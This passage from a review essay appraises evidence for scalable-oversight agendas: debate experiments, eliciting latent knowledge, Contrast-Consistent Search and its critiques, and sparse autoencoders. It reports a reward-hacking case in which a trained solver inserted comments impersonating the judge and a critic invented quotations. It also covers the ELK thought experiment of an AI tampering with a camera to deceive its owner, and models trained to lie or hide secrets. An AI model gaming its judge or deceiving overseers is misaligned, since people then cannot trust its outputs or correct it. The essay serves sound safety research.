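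Later theorists worked on this problem directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, presents a version in which the debater with the correct answer has the better expected result, even with limited computing time and whatever the opponent does. There must still be an honest argument that the debater can work out in the time available. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true, so the estimator doesn't have to name the false part. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026), the best earlier protocol works for problems that can be split into parts in a sufficiently stable way. Li's protocol covers the same problems, and Li proves that no other protocol that uses the human judge only as a source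 of answers can do better on them.

This is real progress on a problem that the agenda's own supporters identified, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing the work without the 2018 paper. The work also passes the first section's test of using an idea particular to the agenda. The theorems still leave out a good deal about training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that earlier theory mostly analysed the game with a known judge and ignored debate's role as a training method. It also shows that a few mistakes by the judge can lead to large errors in what the system learns, and that an adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a judge.

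### Experiments in which the debaters know more

In 2018 no language model could argue better than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested instead giving the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. They tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. But the comparison was with random pixels, so it does not show how well the judge would have done with one adviser and no opponent.

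Most of the later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, with short extracts from the text as evidence. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the text. Some also saw the arguments and extracts, some only the extracts, and some neither. Judges were most accurate when they saw only the extracts, so adding the arguments did not help.

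The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), also by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% with only the story and extracts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both experiments used a baseline of judges with limited time to read the source text, and neither tested judges who had only one adviser.

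In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge completely. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations that the software certified as genuine. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did the arguing, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, not a detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations. It was also bad at lying, so judges often caught it when it was a dishonest adviser.

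Debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often the adviser lies. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. If exactly half of the sessions were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest advisers, slightly better than with debate. Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rate to represent a worst-case version of RLHF in which the model actively misleads its rater. That worry is reasonable, but the rate makes consultancy an easier baseline to beat than a mostly honest assistant would be.

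Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters. They again used certified quotations and a story hidden from the judge, tested several language models, and compared debate with a single adviser and with a judge answering alone. They also tested AI judges who had the full story, but took the figure for people who had the story from earlier annotators. In the table, "judge alone" means a judge who saw only the question and the two answers.

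| Debaters and judges | Debate | Single adviser | Judge alone | Judge with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2022, two turns) | 72.2%, with the text available | Not tested | Not tested | 74.8%, with extracts |
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | About 50% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% | About 50% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
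| AI debaters, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% | About 89%, from earlier annotators |
| AI debaters, AI judges (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

In the 2024 experiments, both human and AI judges scored 28 points higher after a debate than when they judged alone. Compared with hearing from a single adviser, debate raised scores by 10 points for human judges and 22 for AI judges. After a debate, human judges did about as well as people who had read the story, while AI judges scored 17 points below an AI that had read it. The experiment can therefore look like a near-complete success or a partial one, depending on the judge and the baseline.

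The 54% accuracy of AI judges with a single adviser is suspiciously close to the 50% a judge would score by always believing an adviser who is right half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in earlier work had believed the adviser about 90% of the time, and called this a flaw in the comparison. He and his colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and trained a model to debate against copies of itself. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. Michael said that no other method they tried produced a significant improvement of this kind.

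That trend is probably the best evidence from the hidden-story experiments, because an agenda about supervising ever more capable systems needs a method that improves as the systems do. Khan and colleagues found it too. When they selected the arguments that another model rated most persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

But these debaters were "stronger" only because they had the story. In the main 2024 comparison, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. The results also depended heavily on certified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues admit, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out. Two people with a book could help a third who hasn't read it even if debate were useless for supervising an AI that reasons better than its judge. By the standard of the first section, such successes should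 therefore raise confidence in the central claim only a little.

The experiments also simplified the game. Anthropic (2023) described a version in which the judge evaluates the entire argument, with no tree of claims and no single point that decides the debate. Most of the other experiments used the same simplification. The theorem gets its power from a judge who needs to check only one small step, so these results don't test the theorem either.

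### Experiments in which the debaters reason better

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the more relevant case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used weaker models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic, questions about images, and reading comprehension with the article hidden from the judge. On every task except reading comprehension, the judge could see everything the debaters could, so its only disadvantage was that it was less capable.

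The researchers compared debate with consultancy, a judge answering alone and, on the reading tasks, a judge who had the article. Debate did better than consultancy. It also helped on the reading tasks when the judge had no article, but on most other tasks it had little or no advantage over the judge alone. The researchers wrote that strong evidence for debate would be significantly outperforming the judge alone, or even matching a judge with the article, and that "we see neither". They remained optimistic, partly because of caveats about the set-up.

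This is the clearest case in which the choice of baseline reverses the verdict. Debate looks effective compared with consultancy but mostly ineffective compared with an unaided judge. For supervision, the unaided judge is the more important baseline, because developers can always choose not to hold a debate. A judge with the source text is best treated as an upper limit. Falling short of it does not count against debate, which is intended for situations in which nobody can give the judge everything the debater knows.

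In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to work out when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. Because the critic could agree, the setup was less adversarial than the original debate game. The baseline was a single adviser that defended its own answer, so no model had to lie. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic problems, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%.

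Debate improved the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score combines how well the judge recognises right and wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just repeating them. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence made the judge much less likely to check the work. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

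Human judges have been tested less on such questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological topics in front of non-experts, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly did better, but 57.6% isn't far above guessing. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they report p = 1.0 for this, which is no evidence of an effect.

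AI judges gave mixed results. When no one tried to give them false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less to add.

### Multi-agent debate

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues published a method called multi-agent debate, which now has a large literature of its own. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the standard version. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads all the answers and revises its own, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The final answer is the one that most copies give.

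The copies have no assigned sides, and none of them wins. There is also no judge, so no weaker party has to decide whether a stronger one is telling the truth. If all the copies share a misconception, they can agree on it immediately. The method may be useful, but it is about equally likely to succeed whether or not a weak judge can supervise a strong debater, so its success has almost no bearing on the 2018 claim.

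Multi-agent debate also has a simpler alternative, which is to collect the answers and take a vote without any discussion. If a model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority of five independent answers would be right about 84% of the time. Answers from one model are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller, but some of the apparent benefit of discussion may come just from asking five times. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats voting as debate with zero rounds and compares it with several kinds of multi-agent debate, using five copies in each case.

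Choi and colleagues concluded that voting accounts for most of the gains attributed to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a similar result with open-weight models. Debate beat voting only slightly on average because its wins and losses largely cancelled out. The paper also says that several well-known papers on the method did not give the alternatives an equal computing budget. Newer variants sometimes do better. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), one variant scored 94.5% against 90.7% for voting on one test, but 72.2% against 74.6% on another.

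The shared name causes confusion in both directions. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues as an example of multi-agent debate, and Khan and colleagues list Du's paper among earlier work with AI debaters. Elasky and colleagues explicitly separate the two kinds of debate. Readers who don't may credit the safety proposal with better scores on maths tests, or blame it for losing to a vote in experiments that didn't test it.

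### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Most experiments so far have asked models to debate without training them to win. This leaves out the main idea of the 2018 proposal and also its main danger, because training gives a model thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested debate with this training. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a judge's mistakes, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI does the judging.

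They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The model solved a problem as Alice, then criticised the solution as Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training and acted as the judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in favour, *r*, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. The baseline used the same judge and Alice, without Bob. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them in training only for a third version, which served as an upper bound.

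Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. The best accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

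The two-point gain is small, and the baseline shows that a weaker judge, which could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, can improve a stronger model even without an opponent. The stability is more valuable than the gain, because on a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

Other parts of the experiment fit the 2018 proposal less well. In early runs Bob won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, until the researchers limited him to 150 words. They think that fooling the judge probably happens by default. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob often bluffed and invented quotations from Alice, though a rebuttal from Alice partly compensated for the judge's weakness. When the researchers tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, he learned to do so only slowly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had hoped that both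 debaters would end up telling the truth as convincingly as they could. Here Alice's answers improved even though Bob was often dishonest, so the experiment supports the training method more than it supports the central claim.

Kenton and colleagues describe similar behaviour in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

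It is less clear how much credit belongs to debate and how much to the broader idea of having one AI check another. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by sampling many solutions and criticisms, then selecting the ones that did best with a weak judge. Adding an ordinary critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest criticisms produced no measurable further improvement. The critic helped more than giving the solver extra room to think on programming and visual puzzles, but less on formal proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions, and the group says that stronger selection might change the result. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that did not train alongside Alice gave no improvement over the baseline. If they are right, the competition itself matters, and competition is the part of the method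 most specific to debate.

In 2025 Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, who support the agenda and were working with UK AISI, sketched a debate-based safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument needs debate to provide a trustworthy reward, and it also depends on assumptions about whether training converges, how widely the debaters explore, and whether obfuscated arguments can win. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only a narrower version of the first requirement. The sketch is useful for assigning credit because people can see which step a new result supports.

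The most direct tests of whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger debater are experiments in which both see the same problem and the judge is simply worse at it. The 2024 DeepMind results are mild evidence against the claim that it can, while those of Elasky and colleagues support it under certain conditions. The 2026 training run is the best evidence for the claim, because the same judge failed badly without debate and the test could easily have gone the other way. It should make a sceptic noticeably more confident in the claim, but mainly for modest gaps in ability. Debate was proposed for systems far more capable than their judges, on questions to which nobody has the answers, whereas Alice finished about eight points ahead of the judge, on problems with a definite answer, and the two models came from the same family.

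## Eliciting latent knowledge and the search for a truth direction

Amplification and debate are both attempts to build a better judge. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano turned instead to getting an AI to report what it already knows. His new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. People have since applied the name to a good deal of experimental work, including a search for a "truth direction" in the activations of language models.

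### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the vault only through a camera. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions predicted to produce a video people would like. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looked fine.

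The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough AI might get around those too. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use the information already in the predictor's computations. The predictor can't predict that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond unless those computations somehow reflect the hacking. So they added a second output, the reporter, which shares the computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can see exactly what happened.

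Two very different reporters would answer every easy question correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and uses them to answer. A human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. When a plan removes the diamond but the video still shows it in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

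The translator and the simulator give the same answers on correctly labelled training data, so that data can't favour the translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the data can favour the simulator, because it copies those mistakes and so fits the data better.

ARC wanted a strategy that works even in the worst case. Its researchers played a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a possible world in which it fails. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal. ARC also ran a contest, and one proposal given an honourable mention in *ELK prize results* compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The video is the same in both, so a human simulator gives the same answer, and developers could reward reporters whose answers differ between the two worlds. *Mechanistic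 anomaly detection and ELK* describes ARC's next approach, which started from the same diamond example.

The agenda's central claim is that some way of training a reporter reliably produces the direct translator, even where people can't check the answers. Evidence that a model's activations contain information about truth does little to support this claim, because the thought experiment starts from the assumption that the information is there and the difficulty is in extracting it.

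### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) chose an easier version of the problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They noted that ARC treated the problem as a worst-case theoretical question, whereas they wanted to make progress with existing models. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which were true, since humans can only label what they know.

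They relied on the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. They expected few features in a language model other than truth to be logically consistent in this way. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps.

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
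3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version, so as to minimise the average over all pairs of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

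The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is the confidence loss, which stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question about cats. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the total would be 0.25. CCS then averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives 0.85, so its answer is yes.

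A probe that gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 would have the same loss of 0.05, but its answer would be no. The loss therefore can't be used to distinguish truth from falsehood. Burns and colleagues described a way to choose between the two readings without labels, but in their tests they took whichever was more accurate. This uses a little information from the answer key, and it means that CCS can never score below 50%.

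They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the main baseline, they asked the model directly and adjusted the cut-off so that it gave each answer half the time. The table also shows results from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most, which they applied to the differences within the same pairs. The last column shows results from a probe trained on the correct answers, which serves as a ceiling.

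| Model | Asking directly | CCS | PCA on the same pairs | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS beat direct questioning by four points on average, but most of that came from T5, which gained 12.7 points. The other four models gained less than two points on average.

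A probe was meant to recover the truth when the model's own answers are false, rather than to answer questions more accurately. Burns and colleagues tried to simulate this by starting the prompt with several questions and wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model still represented the correct answers internally. But a footnote reports that correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as wrong ones, so UnifiedQA may simply have done badly on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The researchers did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up, but they suggested doing so as a stress test in later work.

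### What drove the accuracy

PCA makes no explicit use of logical consistency, yet it came within about a point of CCS, as Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) report in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that Emmons's comparison suggests much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not matter much. PCA does look for a direction that separates the two halves of each pair, which is somewhat like asking for confident and opposite answers. But the argument that CCS finds truth, rather than some other prominent feature, depended on the loss. In 2025 Schouten and Bloem rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of calculation behind PCA, and got similar performance. They described the original loss as only partially understood.

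In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) thought that people had often got "a bit carried away" with the results. Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. One finding in CCS's favour was that a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS had found something the datasets share rather than a different trick for each one.

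Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, which makes 50% a misleading baseline. On new questions, the trained probes' loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every statement a probability of 0.4 (0.04 for consistency plus 0.16 for confidence). These probes often marked both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, and still got the right answer on average, so their accuracy can't have come from satisfying the laws of logic. On GPT-J, adding a remark such as "That's right!" to the end of the text sometimes made CCS much worse, at least in the last layer.

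Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions it had already found, and got at least twenty probes with similar accuracy, which seems to count against a single truth direction. One of the CCS researchers replied in the comments that the twenty probes might classify statements in nearly the same way, and that 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for random probes, means one-fifth as many errors. Both points are fair. If information about a fact is spread across the activations, many directions will reveal it, so twenty directions need not represent twenty different beliefs. But the same researcher agreed that nobody knew whether the feature corresponded to the model's beliefs, and doubted that current models have beliefs "in any deep sense".

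CCS's performance also varied a lot between runs, datasets and models, according to EleutherAI, a research group that developed a successor. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the original datasets all had equal numbers of each answer, and shows that CCS can fail on unbalanced datasets, which a developer can't balance without knowing the answers.

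### Features that are not knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, challenged the reasoning behind the loss. They proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, a feature *h* could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If the probe sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two always add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe then answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters, but has the same loss as a perfect judge of truth.

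The theorem shows that such probes exist, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. A linear probe can use *h* only if the model's activations already combine it with the label in the right way. The researchers therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. No real dataset looks like this, so the researchers next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. CCS, PCA and a third unsupervised method mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. A probe trained with labels worked well in every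 experiment, so the right information was in the activations, but the unsupervised methods found something else.

In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The final question did not include her answer, but almost half of the CCS probes still got companies wrong, as she would have, while doing fairly well on other topics. PCA was less affected. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy also depended on wording that should not matter, such as an introduction describing a careful professor.

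The Alice experiments bear directly on ELK, because the beliefs of a character, or of a person watching the vault's camera, can be as consistent as the truth. CCS might still find the direct translator, but nothing in its loss favours the translator over the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may have tracked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

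Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what many different groups and famous people believe. Nobody has settled this disagreement about how models work inside.

The original accuracy figures also provide little evidence about whether CCS finds truth or what a well-informed person would say. People knew the answers to the questions in all ten datasets, so a probe for one could have scored as well as a probe for the other.

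### Credit for the problem and the method

ARC's report named the problem and gave a memorable example of it, but ARC acknowledged that other researchers had pointed it out in various forms over the previous decade. EleutherAI ran a project called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and credits ARC with identifying the problem. The distinction between the two reporters is still useful because it helps researchers know which wrong answer to look for.

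CCS deserves a different kind of credit, because Burns and colleagues turned a vague hope into a short formula with public code. They called it an initial step, and within about a year other people had found where it worked, which parts of it mattered and what it picked up instead of truth. Many alignment proposals never become definite enough for others to test this way. The contrast pairs have also outlasted the loss. Farquhar and colleagues, the harshest critics, acknowledge that the pairs may still be useful for studying models.

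ELK and CCS are less closely linked than their shared vocabulary suggests. Burns and colleagues discuss ELK only briefly, among related work, and their experiments don't depend on it. ARC therefore can't take much credit for the accuracy of CCS. Nor do the failures of CCS refute ARC, which by its own standard would have rejected the method after a single counterexample.

### Models with planted falsehoods and secrets

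CCS needed to be tested on models that give false answers despite knowing the correct ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provided such a test by using models trained to give false answers. This is a better test than a misleading prompt because the researchers control when the model answers falsely and can compare its answers with what a probe finds.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) takes this further by introducing three families of models trained to keep a secret, which an auditor tries to discover with or without access to the model's internals. Several techniques raised the auditor's success rate, and the models are public, so other groups can use them as a benchmark. This is useful preparation for examining a model that may be hiding something. However, the researchers chose the secrets, and people can easily understand each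 one once they find it, whereas in the vault the AI's plan is too complicated for the owner to follow.

### Elicitation without labels in 2025 and 2026

Burns later moved to Anthropic and helped develop a more successful unsupervised method. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that labels a whole dataset at once. It looks for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels for identifying common misconceptions, checking maths solutions and judging helpfulness. A chat assistant trained this way from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5 did better than a similar one trained with human supervision.

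The new algorithm relies on the model's predictions of text, something CCS was meant to avoid, so its results do not vindicate CCS, even though the two methods share a researcher, an aim and the use of logical consistency. In 2022, Burns and colleagues wrote that consistency methods that start from a model's outputs were of limited use for their main goals, because training had taught the model to imitate people. The 2025 results show that developers can get a lot out of a model without labels, but not that there is a truth direction or that the method would prefer truth to what people believe.

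Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists *Unsupervised Elicitation* under methods that guide a model during its initial training, and a paper on quirky models under the use of AI to align AI. These headings don't show that both papers grew out of the same line of research.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this family of methods under more realistic conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They included CCS, PCA, a method related to the 2025 algorithm that needs less compute, and easy-to-hard probes, which learn from labelled examples of a simple task. ARC's report began with the easy-to-hard strategy. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model.

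Three conditions caused trouble:

- **Distracting features.** When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When asked whether politicians' and other public statements were factually correct, nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead.
- **Unbalanced examples.** The researchers trained the methods on computer commands that were all or almost all safe, then asked them to rank safe commands above malicious ones. No method that learned from these commands ranked more than 75% of such pairs correctly. An easy-to-hard probe managed 87% on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% on an 8-billion-parameter one.
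- **Questions without a definite answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about maths.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and adding labelled easy examples to CCS, but neither solved the problem reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed removing distracting features by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, but this did not change Canavan and colleagues' conclusions. Some results were better than they expected. For example, CCS did at least as well when every maths solution in its training set was wrong as when half were right. But the test with a character's endorsement closely resembles the Alice experiment, and the main failure was the same more than two years later.

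The earlier work is still cited as evidence that models know more than they express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) motivates its method with ELK and cites CCS as one of three results suggesting that the gap between knowledge and output is real. It doesn't mention the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. The paper is careful to refer only to "truth-related information", which CCS did find, but a reader who stopped there would still think too highly of CCS.

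Their own method adds a description of the evaluator, such as how easily they are swayed, to each training example. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator to the model and hope it behaves accordingly. In one test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time with the descriptions and 47.9% without them, though three of the nine training runs failed to improve. This is an interesting way to get better results from flawed feedback, but anyone can check a one-digit sum, so the test was quite likely to succeed even if the method can't produce a direct translator.

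### Where people cannot check the answer

None of these experiments distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator on questions that people can't check. TruthfulQA is a partial test, because many people get its questions wrong. A simulator of an average person would fail it, but a simulator of a well-informed person would pass, since well-informed people wrote the answer key. The experiments with quirky and secretive models distinguish a model's output from its latent knowledge, but they don't distinguish that knowledge from what a person with the same facts would conclude.

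Researchers could imitate the vault more closely by training the reporter on labels from people who see only part of the evidence, while keeping an answer key to themselves. They would then ask the reporter about cases in which those people are systematically wrong. Its answers would match the key if it were a direct translator, and the people's answers if it were a human simulator. The experiments with Alice and with the endorsed maths solutions are the closest to this so far, because they distinguish the truth from somebody's opinion. In those experiments, the unsupervised methods' answers often matched the opinion.

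Success in such an imitation would be much stronger evidence than anything above, but developers would still have to trust that the method also works when nobody knows the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using these methods to catch an AI that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. In that case, people would not notice the method failing until something went badly wrong.

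## Sparse autoencoders and the comparison with simpler methods

Contrast-Consistent Search looked for a single truth direction in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn without labels, but they find tens of thousands of directions, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. SAEs became a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. Researchers have since compared SAEs with much simpler methods on the same tasks, so we can say fairly precisely what they have added so far.

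### How a sparse autoencoder works

People often call each position in a list of activations a neuron. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret a model by finding out what each neuron responds to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. On this view, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature, such as "legal terminology", as a direction across many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so the features interfere very little as long as only a few are active at once. Each neuron then contributes to many features, which would explain why it responds to unrelated things.

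An SAE is a small network that tries to undo this. It takes a list of activations *x* and computes a much longer list of coefficients, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from a learned dictionary of directions, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, plus a constant *b*:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension of the activations. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

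‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so the SAE learns to describe each input with only a few. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two features with coefficients of 3 and 4 leave an error of 2. The loss is 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5. A third feature with a coefficient of 1 might reduce the error to 1.8, but the loss would rise to 1.8 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.8, so the SAE leaves that feature out even if it represents something real. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical discussion of SAEs from Stanford, notes that this sparsity penalty is why the reconstruction always loses information in practice.

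The loss has no term for whether a direction means anything to a person or whether the model uses it. People find that out later by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly or, more often, by using a language model to suggest a label from those texts.

### From real concepts to reconstruction scores

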